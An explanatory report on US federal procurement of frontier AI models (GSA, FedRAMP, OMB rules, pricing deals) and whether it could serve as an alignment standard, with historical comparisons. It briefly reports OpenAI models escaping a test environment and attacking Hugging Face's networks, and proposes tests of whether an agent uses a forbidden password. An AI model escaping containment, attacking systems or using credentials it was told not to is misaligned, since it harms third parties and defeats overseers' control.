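# Government procurement review as a de facto alignment standard for frontier AI models

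## How the US government buys an AI model, and what an alignment standard would require

Procurement review means the checks a government makes on a product before buying it and while using it. When a US agency wants a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems on the market, those checks cover the security of the cloud service that runs it, the risks of the intended use, the price and the contract terms. No federal law sets a general standard for a model's alignment, the degree to which it does what its developers and users legitimately intend, even when unmonitored or under pressure. People therefore sometimes take the purchasing checks for a de facto standard, a requirement that suppliers meet in practice although no law imposes it on them generally.

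Different offices run the procurement checks for different reasons, and none set out to write an alignment standard.

### From catalogue to daily use

OpenAI's ChatGPT has gone through the whole sequence, starting with a listing by the General Services Administration (GSA). GSA does centralized purchasing for the federal government and oversees more than $110 billion of goods and services under federal contracts. In August 2025 it added ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini to its Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue with contract terms already in place. Without such terms, an agency would ordinarily spend months negotiating its own, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025). GSA decides who gets on the list. Its officials said they had vetted the models for performance and security but did not disclose the contract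 terms, according to CDO Magazine's *US Adds OpenAI, Google, Anthropic to Approved Federal AI Vendor List* (2025).

Agencies use ChatGPT as a cloud service, so OpenAI also needed clearance from the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), a GSA office that reviews the security of cloud services for federal use. That same month, FedRAMP (2025) opened a priority lane for AI assistants, and the first product in it was ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for organizations. OpenAI reached the "Moderate" level, which covers controlled but unclassified information, in April 2026. FedRAMP has since renamed its levels. In November, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported that ChatGPT holds a pilot certification in Class C, the closest match to the old Moderate.

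Each agency must still authorize a certified service before using it. Its authorizing officials, who are senior managers, review the security evidence and sign an authorization to operate, by which they accept the risk of running the system. When OpenAI (2026) announced the April clearance, it said use remained "subject to each agency's policies and authorization decisions."

An agency that is still undecided can try models on USAi, GSA's platform for experimenting with products from several companies. Its console lets agencies run standard test suites, compare models side by side and record measures of performance, safety and bias, according to *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025). The agency decides what to test and how to interpret the results. USAi was free from its launch in August 2025 until GSA introduced fees in September 2026. *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't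 free?* (Bracken, 2026) describes how a GSA official now argues that USAi is worth paying for because GSA handles acquisition and testing, so that agency teams "can just rapidly turn the key." Although agencies can run their own tests on USAi, one that accepts this offer relies on GSA's testing and may do little of its own.

The government's specialist model testers are not part of this sequence and have no vote on what an agency buys. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit in the Commerce Department, evaluates frontier models before and after public release under agreements with their developers. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The unit has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

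The agency then makes its own decision about risk, under rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda bind agencies on buying and using AI. The main one is M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which is addressed to all executive agencies. It requires each agency to name a chief AI officer, who promotes the agency's use of AI and makes sure it follows the rules. Its minimum safeguards apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a significant effect on rights or safety (quoted in Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*).

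At GSA, for example, a committee from across the agency reviews every proposed use of AI by its own staff. For a high-impact use, the office that wants the system must write an impact statement and a plan for testing it in real conditions, and the chief AI officer or a delegate must evaluate it. A board of senior executives, which the deputy administrator chairs and the chief AI officer co-chairs, approves high-impact uses and can order the shutdown of a system that breaks the rules. The chief AI officer and the board can also grant a waiver, which formally allows the use of a system that does not meet a required safeguard. GSA had granted no waivers when Whitman described the process in September 2025.

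Two features of this arrangement matter for alignment. First, the officer whose job is to promote AI also carries out the evaluation that GSA calls independent, and is involved in the waivers. Second, the review applies to each use of a model, so the same model may face the full set of safeguards when it helps decide on benefits and far fewer when it drafts meeting notes. GSA even exempts the stage at which an office examines a product only to decide whether to buy it.

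GSA negotiates contract terms centrally through OneGov, its programme of government-wide price deals, and each agency decides whether to order. The first ChatGPT deal cost $1 per agency. Will (2026) reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* that its successor runs from October 2026 to the end of 2028 and charges by use, at half the normal price. GSA has also written contract language specifically for AI, which took effect on 19 October 2026, according to Robles (2026) in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*.

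More than a million government employees had access to ChatGPT by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used it to produce most first drafts of literature reviews in under 30 minutes, work that once took days or months.

Meanwhile, the model behind the product kept changing. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to the public on 9 July 2026 and to federal customers the next day. Staff at the Department of Health and Human Services had several of them by the end of the month. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) explained that OpenAI needed no new certification because FedRAMP certifies the cloud service, and ChatGPT Enterprise was already cleared. So the supplier decided when a new model entered the authorized product, and the department decided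 whether to switch it on for its staff.

The steps do not always come in this order. The $1 deal for ChatGPT dates from 2025, months before the Moderate clearance. GSA agreed a price of $0.42 per agency for Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. That deal took effect at once, but GSA offered agencies only an "upgrade path" to FedRAMP-aligned subscriptions.

### Three things that "safe to buy" can mean

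An official who calls a model safe to buy may mean that the service hosting it is secure, that the model performs the task reliably, or that its behaviour is aligned. A product can meet one of these standards and fall far short of another.

A hosting service is secure if outsiders cannot get at the data or take over the system. Microsoft's security failed in 2023, when hackers whom the US government linked to China used a stolen signing key to read email accounts at the State and Commerce Departments, including the commerce secretary's. The breach did not involve an AI model, but if those mailboxes had contained chatbot conversations, the hackers could have read them too, however well the chatbot behaved.

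Reliability is how consistently a model gives correct, usable results in the task an agency bought it for. In a well-known failure, New York City's official chatbot for business owners told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal, as the news site The Markup found in 2024. The chatbot was wrong about the kind of question it was meant to answer, though nobody had broken into it and there was no reason to think it was pursuing an aim of its own.

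Alignment concerns what a model does with its abilities, and greater ability can make an alignment failure worse. In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped a test environment and attacked the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident was partly a security failure, because OpenAI's containment failed. But the models themselves carried out the attack, and a perfectly secure federal cloud would not have stopped them. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, treated the incident as a security matter in his response on 23 July. He said of companies that were careless about information security, "I don't want you in the federal marketplace," Nextgov/FCW reported. The GPT-5.6 models were still available to agencies on 4 August.

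FedRAMP covers security, the first of these properties. An agency's tests in real conditions mainly measure reliability. No step is specifically for alignment. GSA's test plans list safety alongside accuracy, robustness and equity, so they allow an alignment test but don't require one.

### Why people look to purchasing anyway

The rules are fairly explicit about their limits. M-25-21 "governs only agencies' own use of AI" and excludes national security systems. It also excludes work on general methods and standards for testing AI, which is roughly what an alignment standard would be. FedRAMP's mandate is security, and OneGov is about price.

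The alternatives are weaker still. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that President Trump asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact in September 2026, and that by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them. The story describes CAISI as having $10 million a year, no permanent head and no recent publications. It contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes vehicles into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. A bill to put CAISI into law cleared a House committee in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

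Government purchasing at least involves officials who must approve a purchase and suppliers who want that approval. Buyers have also started to talk about how models behave. When GSA listed the three assistants in 2025, its purchasing chief at the time, Josh Gruenbaum, said the agency was focusing on models that prioritize truthfulness, accuracy, transparency and freedom from ideological bias. Truthfulness is a property of the model that server security can't provide. If GSA can prefer truthful models, it could in principle also refuse models that deceive their users or ignore instructions to stop. Whether that would amount to a standard depends on what GSA bases the preference on.

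### Five conditions for a meaningful bar

A purchasing check would need to meet at least the following conditions before a pass could count as evidence of alignment. A check that met all of them could still test for the wrong behaviour.

1. It measures the model's behaviour. Somebody has to run the model and record what it does. FedRAMP's priority lane asked for features such as single sign-on, for separation of customer data, for demand from several agencies, for a place on GSA's Schedule and for readiness to finish the security review within two months. A supplier could satisfy all of that with a model that lies to its users. A behavioural test might leave a working password among an AI agent's files, tell the agent not to use it, and count how often it does.

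2. Its threshold is fixed before the test. M-25-21 tells agencies to have a plan for suspending high-impact AI that is "not performing at an appropriate level," and the phrase itself sets no number. Suppose the agent uses the forbidden password in 4% of runs. An agency that is keen to go ahead can look at that figure and decide that anything under 5% is appropriate. If it had written down 1% beforehand, the same result would be a failure.

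3. Its evidence does not depend on the supplier alone. FedRAMP relies on outside assessors to verify what cloud companies say about their security, but the companies pay the assessors, a conflict of interest that Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, points out. CAISI comes closer to meeting this condition. Its evaluators test the models themselves, and developers frequently hand over versions with reduced safeguards so that the evaluators can see what the model is capable of. Even so, it gets the models because developers agree to provide them.

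4. Someone can refuse. A finding has to reach a person with the power to stop the purchase or the use. CAISI's testers may well be the most skilled in government, yet nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to them, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observes. GSA's board of executives is in the opposite position: it can order a shutdown, but it is a general management body whose members include the heads of finance, personnel and communications.

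5. It is checked again when the model changes. The version of ChatGPT that FedRAMP cleared in April 2026 offered GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 followed in July, and in September OpenAI was promoting GPT-6 Astra to agencies as part of the new price deal. GSA does require a fresh security authorization when AI enhancements reach an existing IT tool, and it makes offices re-register their uses of AI every year. But a use that an office registered in April 2026 would not come up for renewal until April 2027, at least two generations of models later.

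## How a government purchasing requirement can become a standard for the whole market

A purchasing check directly binds only the product the government buys. Even one that met all five conditions would affect the models that banks, schools and the public use only if suppliers found it worthwhile to change those too. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) suggests they might. The Pentagon is the government's biggest technology buyer, and its contract requirements "can become de facto rules and spread beyond military systems."

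### The supplier's decision

When a large buyer such as a government sets a condition, suppliers that want the sale must either change their ordinary product or build a separate version for the government. If selling one version to everybody is cheaper, private customers also get a product that meets the government's requirement, without having asked for it.

Four quantities matter here. R is the government revenue at stake, and S is the extra sales a supplier makes elsewhere because government approval impresses other customers. C_all is the cost of meeting the bar in every version, including the loss of any private customers who dislike the change. C_gov is the cost of a version for the government alone. A supplier complies if

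R + S > min(C_all, C_gov)

and the requirement spreads to the rest of the market only if, in addition, C_all < C_gov.

Suppose that R is $100 million and S is $20 million, which makes compliance worth $120 million. The costs below are invented.

| Requirement | C_all | C_gov | What the supplier does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log every action an AI agent takes | $30 million | $50 million | Adds logging to every version |
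| Answer political questions in a prescribed way | $400 million, mostly lost customers | $10 million | Builds a government version |
| Rebuild the system so that its security can be proved mathematically | $900 million | $300 million | Gives up the government's business |

A bigger contract could change the third outcome but would not change the second, because the supplier would still have no reason to give private customers a version they dislike.

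The rule assumes S is the same whichever version the supplier builds, which is often wrong. A bank may pay extra only if its own copy meets the requirement. The supplier then loses S by building a separate version for the government, so the requirement spreads if C_all − S < C_gov. A requirement that costs $60 million to meet everywhere and $50 million for the government alone would therefore spread if S exceeded $10 million.

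### Computer security: features that spread and features that did not

The US government tried to move a whole market this way in August 1983, when the National Computer Security Center, a Defense Department body, published criteria for rating commercial operating systems. People called it the Orange Book, after its cover. The ratings rose from D through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. A C2 system had to make users log in, let them control access to their files and keep an audit record. Systems rated B1 or higher also needed "mandatory" controls, which stop a program from copying secret information to a place where someone with a lower clearance could read it.

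Lipner, who reviewed the original Orange Book and later ran Microsoft's secure-development programme, recounts its history in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015). The Center expected vendors to pass C2 quickly and then move on to higher ratings, because it assumed that private customers would also want mandatory controls, but they didn't. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher. Digital Equipment cancelled a high-security evaluation that year for lack of a market, and IBM gave its B2 system away to a consulting company.

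The government had lowered its goal by then. A 1987 policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems. Completed evaluations at all levels rose from two or three a year in the 1980s to 17 in 1994, though repeat evaluations of the same products inflate the count. Most vendors submitted their standard operating system for evaluation, so an agency would have found it hard to buy one that had not been evaluated at C2.

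The decision rule fits both outcomes. Logins and audit records were useful to everybody, so vendors could put them in the ordinary product. Mandatory controls made systems awkward to use (a secure messaging system tested in a Navy experiment was almost unusable), so C_all was high, and the government bought too few such systems to cover C_gov. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added the C2 features anyway. His overall verdict is negative, partly because the government was too small a market to change how vendors built their products.

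C2 evaluations also produced a lot of paperwork. The Orange Book required little design documentation at that level, but by the mid-1980s evaluators were insisting on more because they could not understand the systems without it. Vendors hired staff and contractors to write documents for the evaluators, which the vendors' own developers did not use. The requirements also kept changing. In 1988 an entry in the evaluators' online forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security."

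The international Common Criteria, which replaced the Orange Book at the end of the 1990s, inherited the problem. *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a retrospective on the scheme, observes that vendors wrote the documentation after the fact, which does nothing to make a design more trustworthy. Independent researchers who tested commercial products for weaknesses found that evaluated products resisted attack no better than the rest. In 2014 the American branch of the scheme stopped broad evaluations of operating systems because it judged them not worth the cost. Yet by 2015, Lipner reports, 17 countries were running Common Criteria evaluations and nine more accepted the results. The requirement had spread without making the products noticeably safer. Writing documents was a cheaper way for vendors to pass than building either of the versions in the decision rule. A purchasing check that covered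 only an AI company's written safety policies would invite the same response.

FIPS 140, the federal standard for the software and hardware modules that encrypt data, had a more practical effect. An accredited laboratory tests a module, the National Institute of Standards and Technology validates it, and agencies must use validated modules to protect sensitive information. O'Reilly's *Appendix C. The Orange Book, FIPS PUBS, and the Common Criteria* attributes the quick influence of such standards to the government being both their author and one of the largest customers. Validated modules are now inside products that companies sell everywhere, but Windows and Red Hat's version of Linux leave "FIPS mode" off unless an administrator turns it on. When compliance is an optional setting, C_gov is low and private users may never see the stricter behaviour. A validation also covers only one version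 of a module, so after a security fix an agency may have to choose between the validated version and the repaired one.

### Airbags and green buildings

In the early 1980s, American carmakers were resisting airbags. GSA asked for cars that had them, and Ford, the only bidder, supplied 5,000 Tempo sedans with driver-side airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, paid the additional cost. *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984), a report by GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, estimated this at $1,050 a car, or a little over $5 million in all. GAO expected the fleet to show whether the industry could produce airbags, whether they were reliable and whether drivers would accept them, but it did not expect statistically significant evidence on injuries.

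Transportation Secretary Dole (1985) said in *Delivery of Ford Airbag Cars* that she hoped the purchase would "encourage manufacturers to make this technology available in the marketplace" and that private companies would buy similar fleets. Roberts (1989), in *Crash Experience of Government Sponsored Air Bag Vehicles Through March 31, 1989*, counted 126 crashes in which a Tempo's airbag inflated, over an estimated 250 million miles. None of these crashes caused a severe or critical injury. In another collision, a driver died when the impact was so violent that it destroyed the car's electrical system before the airbag could inflate.

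By then Chrysler had made driver-side airbags standard on six car lines, according to Automotive Fleet's *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags* (1988). Regulation, rather than the government's purchase, may explain this. In July 1984, before Ford delivered the first Tempo, Dole had signed an order requiring driver-side airbags or automatic seat belts in all vehicles by 1989, according to Automotive Fleet's *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years* (2004). Carmakers would soon need automatic protection whatever GSA bought. The fleet probably gave Ford practice and gave everyone a reassuring safety record, but it put little financial pressure on anybody because NHTSA had paid C_gov itself.

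The green-building case has better evidence because it includes a comparison group. Many cities require new municipal buildings to earn LEED certification, which a nonprofit council awards on a points system. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) examined whether such rules also changed what private developers built. It used data on 735 California cities from 2001 to 2008 to compare 26 cities that had adopted a rule for government buildings with 180 that had not. The cities were matched on population and on the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of how much residents cared about the environment.

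Each year that a city had a policy was associated with 2.1 more private projects registered for LEED. The average city had 7.4 such projects in total over the whole period, and the paper reports the effect as a 30% increase. Registrations rose 12% in neighbouring cities with no policy of their own. A second analysis, which compared the same cities before and after adoption, also found a positive effect, but it was statistically significant only for the neighbours. Matching also can't rule out that unmeasured differences between the cities contributed to the results.

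The number of local architects, contractors and other professionals who passed the LEED exam grew under the policies. Developers had been waiting for expertise that professionals had little reason to acquire without customers, and the city's demand gave both a reason to start. Greater awareness of green building does not seem to explain the spread, because it should have produced a stronger response in greener cities, and it did not. Something similar could happen with AI. If agencies paid for serious tests of model behaviour, they would support testing firms that private buyers could hire too.

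LEED also had advantages that an alignment requirement lacks. The standard existed before the cities adopted it, and certified buildings command higher rents. LEED shares one weakness with the Common Criteria in that its points reward design features, some as cheap as a bike rack, more than measured energy use. Simcoe and Toffel describe the evidence on operating costs as mixed.

### How much federal business is worth to an AI company

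Government accounts for 26% of American spending on maintenance and repair construction, which Simcoe and Toffel give as one reason to expect spillovers from LEED rules. They warn against extending their result to markets where the government's share is small, and its share of the frontier AI market is small.

The first OneGov deals charged each agency $1 for ChatGPT, $1 for Claude, 47 cents for Gemini and 42 cents for Grok. If 500 agencies had bought all four, the companies would have collected $1,445 in total. The new ChatGPT deal should bring in more. Will reports that OpenAI is waiving a licence fee of $15 per user per month. Charging that fee to the million government users it already has would raise $180 million a year, before any charge for usage.

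The Pentagon offered larger sums. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. It made deals with the same ceiling with Google, OpenAI and xAI that summer. The maximum of $100 million a year is about 0.2% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, which *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) puts at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. Annualized revenue is an informal measure, typically extrapolated from a short period, but no reasonable adjustment would raise the Pentagon's share much. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate at which it earns the full $200 million in a little over a day.

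Direct sales understate R, however, because the government can also affect what its contractors buy. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Anthropic is contesting in court. Defence contractors must now certify that they do not use its models in their Pentagon work (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's executives told the court that more than $150 million in annual revenue depended on existing and expected Defense Department contracts. They expected over $500 million a year from the whole public sector, and said that revenue from contractors and other customers dependent on the department could fall by 50% to 100%, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. The finance chief estimated that the total loss in 2026 could range from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion, S&P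 Global reports. Anthropic had an interest in showing the court a large loss, but the gap between $150 million and several billion suggests that most of the potential loss lies outside the Pentagon's own orders.

Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Revenue still grew 45% in the third quarter, months after the designation. Mowshowitz considers that growth disappointing for Anthropic and mainly blames the quality of its models compared with rivals'. The company's shares, which began trading in November, were 45% above their offer price in early December.

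Government approval can put customers off. OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal hours after the action against Anthropic, and the user boycott that followed helped push Claude to the top of the App Store. Within days, OpenAI amended the deal's language on domestic surveillance. In the decision rule, S was probably negative for OpenAI that week. Reputation seems to influence developers more than contract money does, but the government cannot count on it to move them in the direction it wants.

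The other half of the rule concerns whether an AI company would build a separate version for the government. Companies already sell such versions. FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* mentions a "Grok for Government" suite and government-tailored models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppliers can change a model's tone or the requests it refuses with written instructions or some additional training, so those requirements will probably stay in the government version. Training a second frontier model from scratch would cost far more than these contracts could repay. A requirement that meant changing much of a model's training, such as one that an agent must never evade its permissions, would therefore be more likely to spread, especially since private customers want that property too.

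### Cheap offers and lock-in

A company that sells its product for 42 cents presumably expects to earn more later. ProPublica compares the OneGov prices with an offer Microsoft made after a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s. Microsoft promised the government $150 million in technical services and gave federal customers a "free" security upgrade. Once customers had installed the upgrade, switching to a competitor would have been cumbersome and costly, so they had little choice but to pay higher subscription fees when the trial ended. A former salesperson said the plan was "successful beyond what any of us could have imagined." Microsoft says its only aim was to meet an urgent request from the administration.

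Before agencies adopt a product, the prospect of future revenue makes R in the decision rule larger than the price suggests, so a supplier may accept a demanding condition to get in. Once an agency's staff rely on the product, the agency can less credibly threaten to leave. Wide use of a product can also influence the officials who review it, as it did with Microsoft's GCC High. A purchasing requirement is therefore strongest before the cheap offer begins. GSA's deals brought the products in first, and the offer on Grok runs until March 2027.

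Lock-in is not inevitable. The new ChatGPT deal has no platform fee or minimum spend, and replacing a chat assistant is easier than moving an agency's email. Replacing a model gets harder once an agency builds it into its operations. The military reportedly kept using Claude in Iran even after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk. According to a Washington Post account that Tillipman cites, commanders depended on it so heavily that the administration was prepared to use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

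### The argument over governing by purchase

Supporters of using procurement to govern AI value its timing. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* contrasts procurement with the legal review that countries must carry out on new weapons. That review determines whether a military may lawfully use a capability, while a buyer can turn legal and policy aims into technical requirements early enough to influence the design. The article adds that companies also need their own governance.

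That case assumes a buyer who writes specifications. According to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), most federal AI purchases are instead made under Part 12 of the federal purchasing rules, with agencies buying AI as ordinary commercial software on commercial terms. Part 12 is meant to let the government buy what the market already sells, so agencies have limited room to ask companies to build something else.

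Tillipman, associate dean for government procurement law studies at George Washington University, objects to what she calls "regulation by contract" on broader grounds. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and they negotiate it without the public deliberation that goes into a statute. They can also rewrite it quickly, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did. Remedies tend to come late, because a supplier that disputes the government's actions under an ordinary federal contract usually has to keep performing and seek money afterwards. Much of the military's AI buying reportedly uses a more flexible type of agreement, which has only the dispute procedures the two sides write into it.

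Her main concern is whether suppliers can use contracts to restrain the government, whereas here the government's contracts shape what suppliers sell to everyone. This could even answer her first point, since a condition that suppliers built into every version would reach far beyond the parties that signed. But any condition can spread this way, including one that weakens safeguards. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. In the same memo, he told the department to use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The government's biggest technology buyer is therefore pressing suppliers to remove restrictions, at least on military use. GSA has proposed similar contract language for civilian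 agencies.

Demanding contract terms are also of little use if officials don't have time to check compliance. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the Pentagon's strategy, argues that retirements, buyouts and layoffs are shrinking the acquisition workforce just as the strategy gives officials more discretion to waive requirements.

Daniel Castro argues, in a piece that ITIF (2026) summarizes, that Congress should set the rules for surveillance and autonomous weapons, rather than leaving them to executive pressure and private contract terms. A statute can also bind every supplier, whether or not a separate government version is cheaper. Dole's 1984 order similarly bound carmakers that had not bid for GSA's fleet, as well as Ford.

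## What FedRAMP cloud authorization checks in an AI product

FedRAMP authorization comes closest of the checks in the purchasing sequence to a rule for every supplier. Agencies mostly use frontier models as cloud services, and a cloud company that wants federal customers eventually has to go through FedRAMP, whatever it charges. FedRAMP publishes very detailed requirements, nearly all of which concern the service around the model, such as who can log in, where data travels and how quickly the company fixes security weaknesses.

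### The traditional review, step by step

The older process is called Rev5, after the fifth revision of the government's catalogue of security controls. The provider first rates how much harm would result if outsiders read the information its service will hold (confidentiality), if somebody altered it (integrity) or if staff lost access to it (availability). The worst rating sets the impact level of the whole service. Low means limited harm, and Moderate means serious harm. High is for information whose leak "could be expected to have a severe or catastrophic adverse effect," according to government wording quoted in ProPublica's investigation of Microsoft's GCC High.

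The impact level determines how many controls the provider must meet. A control is a single security requirement from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue. FedRAMP has asked for roughly 150 controls at Low and more than 300 at Moderate. xAI, which wants a High authorization for Grok, must meet more than 400, according to FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization*. The catalogue sorts controls into 20 families, such as access control, incident response and personnel security. One control requires the provider to disable the accounts of people who have left.

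Next, the provider writes a system security plan that explains how it meets each control, with diagrams of where data goes and where the service encrypts it. A third-party assessor, an accredited firm that the provider hires, compares the plan with the real system. The assessor reads documents, interviews staff, scans for known weaknesses and tries to break in, for instance by using one customer's account to reach another's data. The plan, the assessor's report and a list of problems still to fix make up the security package.

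A package could lead to an authorization in two ways. An agency that wanted the product could review the package and sign an authorization to operate, after which FedRAMP's own team checked the work, or a board of officials from several departments could issue a provisional authorization for other agencies to build on. FedRAMP (2025) admits that by late 2024 final authorizations were taking more than a year, and sometimes almost two, while the board had shut down unexpectedly for nearly a year. Only a little over 350 services had been authorized in 13 years.

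Authorized providers must keep monitoring their services. In the past this effectively meant periodic vulnerability scans, according to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The new rules add a quarterly report listing incidents, weaknesses the provider has accepted, and the agencies that use the service directly. Agencies have monitoring duties too, and some have not fully met them. In June 2026 GAO recommended that the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration fully implement continuous monitoring, according to *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* (Edwards, 2026).

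### Do once, use many times

Before FedRAMP, each agency vetted cloud services for itself, and two agencies could interpret the same security requirement differently. FedRAMP was founded on the idea of "do once, use many times," in which one thorough review produces a package that other agencies rely on. Each agency still signs its own authorization, but under the FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022, it must presume that the assessment in an existing package is adequate. The second agency to adopt a product can therefore do far less work than the first.

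Reusing an authorization package saves agencies a lot of work, but they also inherit whatever the original review missed. The package has no required section on an AI model's behaviour, so the tenth agency to adopt an assistant may be relying on nine earlier decisions made without examining it.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much reuse goes on. In July 2026 FedRAMP stopped showing reuse figures on its public Marketplace of certified products, according to its change log (FedRAMP, 2026). Will reports that in November FedRAMP said agencies across government were using products with pilot certifications, but that it lacked the data to demonstrate this properly.

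### FedRAMP 20x

GSA announced a replacement process, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025. Under Rev5, a provider might write a paragraph explaining how its engineers log in. Under 20x, it should be able to demonstrate the security outcomes stated in Key Security Indicators, preferably by automated means. For logins, it might use a script that checks whether every engineer's account requires a phishing-resistant login method. The provider can run the script every day, whereas an assessor might check a sample of accounts once a year.

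FedRAMP tested this on volunteers in the summer of 2025. Its *20x Phase 1 Recap* describes a pilot "focused nearly entirely" on the indicators, with 26 complete packages submitted. FedRAMP finished reviewing only 13 during the pilot, because demand was higher than expected and a government shutdown then interrupted the work. Its timeline lists 12 initial authorizations, so almost every product that got a review passed. That could mean the bar was low, or equally that the companies that volunteered first were the ones with good security.

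The process became permanent with the Consolidated Rules for 2026, a single rulebook that FedRAMP released in June and intends to keep until the end of 2028. Rev5 status is expected to end by then, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* (2026). The assessment firm Schellman explains that a company using 20x no longer needs an agency sponsor, because FedRAMP certifies the service directly. Sponsorship had been one of the biggest obstacles for new suppliers, but it also meant that at least one agency had examined the product for its own use before FedRAMP approved it.

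Under the rules, FedRAMP now issues a "certification," while "authorization" refers to an agency's decision to accept the risk. Certifications come in four classes. Class A is a new entry level, Class B corresponds to Low, Class C to Moderate and Class D to High.

On 3 November 2026, Will counted seven Class A certifications under 20x and one full Class C certification. No product had a full certification in Class B or D. Another 12 products held pilot certifications in Class B and about 14 in Class C, and nearly 100 had begun the process. These numbers are small compared with the whole Marketplace, where most products came through Rev5. When FedRAMP emailed providers' security contacts in July to see whether they would respond, 652 services did and 10 did not, which implies about 662 certified services. FedRAMP began the process of revoking the ten services' certifications.

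The companies behind the best-known AI products were at very different stages:

| Company | Product | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | Full 20x certification, Class C |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | Pilot 20x certification, Class C |
| Google | Gemini for Government | Pilot 20x certification, Class B |
| Anthropic | Its own listed service | Has begun the 20x process |
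| xAI | Grok Enterprise for Government | Seeking High by the older route, sponsored by the Department of Agriculture |

The first four entries are from Will's November report, and the entry for xAI is from FedScoop's story earlier in 2026, which cites an estimate that the High process could take a couple of years. Readers can infer little about the models from the order. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, is ahead of Anthropic because its service got through the security process sooner. A company's models can also be available through another company's service. In 2025 Amazon was already offering Claude in a government cloud with its own High authorization.

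In FedScoop's story, Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, calls Grok's biased answers a potential obstacle to its High authorization. They might well discourage an agency or the official who has to sign. But none of the 400-odd controls tests a model for bias, so xAI could meet them all without changing any of Grok's answers.

### The priority lane for AI

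In August 2025 the federal Chief Information Officers Council, made up of agencies' heads of technology, "urgently requested" that FedRAMP prioritize AI assistants, according to GSA. FedRAMP opened a priority track for them six days later.

The five entry criteria covered features for large organizations, data separation, agency demand, a place on GSA's Schedule and readiness for a 20x authorization within two months. FedRAMP defined demand as requests from at least five major agencies or a specific recommendation from the Council, which favoured products that agencies already wanted, whatever the reason. Only the data criterion mentioned the model, requiring that anything it learned from training on a customer's data stay in that customer's environment unless the customer agreed otherwise. Companies that qualified were to email FedRAMP's director, and they received extra help before submitting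 and after authorization, when FedRAMP and its board would "encourage adoption."

The lane shortened the wait for review, but the review itself still took time. FedRAMP put ChatGPT Enterprise on the list in September 2025, with a plan to reach Low authorization by early November. The government shutdown lasted from 1 October to 13 November, and OpenAI announced its Moderate clearance in April 2026. GSA acknowledged that focusing on rapid authorizations would delay some of FedRAMP's other projects.

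### Three failures in a secure service

No control in FedRAMP's Rev5 baselines would detect the error if a certified assistant invented an eligibility rule and stated it confidently to a benefits clerk. The "system and information integrity" controls in SP 800-53 mostly check for tampering, malicious code and malformed input. One of them, SI-15, does have software check that a program's output matches what the user should expect, but it is meant to catch attacks, such as a manipulated database query that returns other people's records. The Rev5 baselines leave SI-15 out, and including it would help little, because a filter without information about benefits law can't distinguish an invented rule from a real one.

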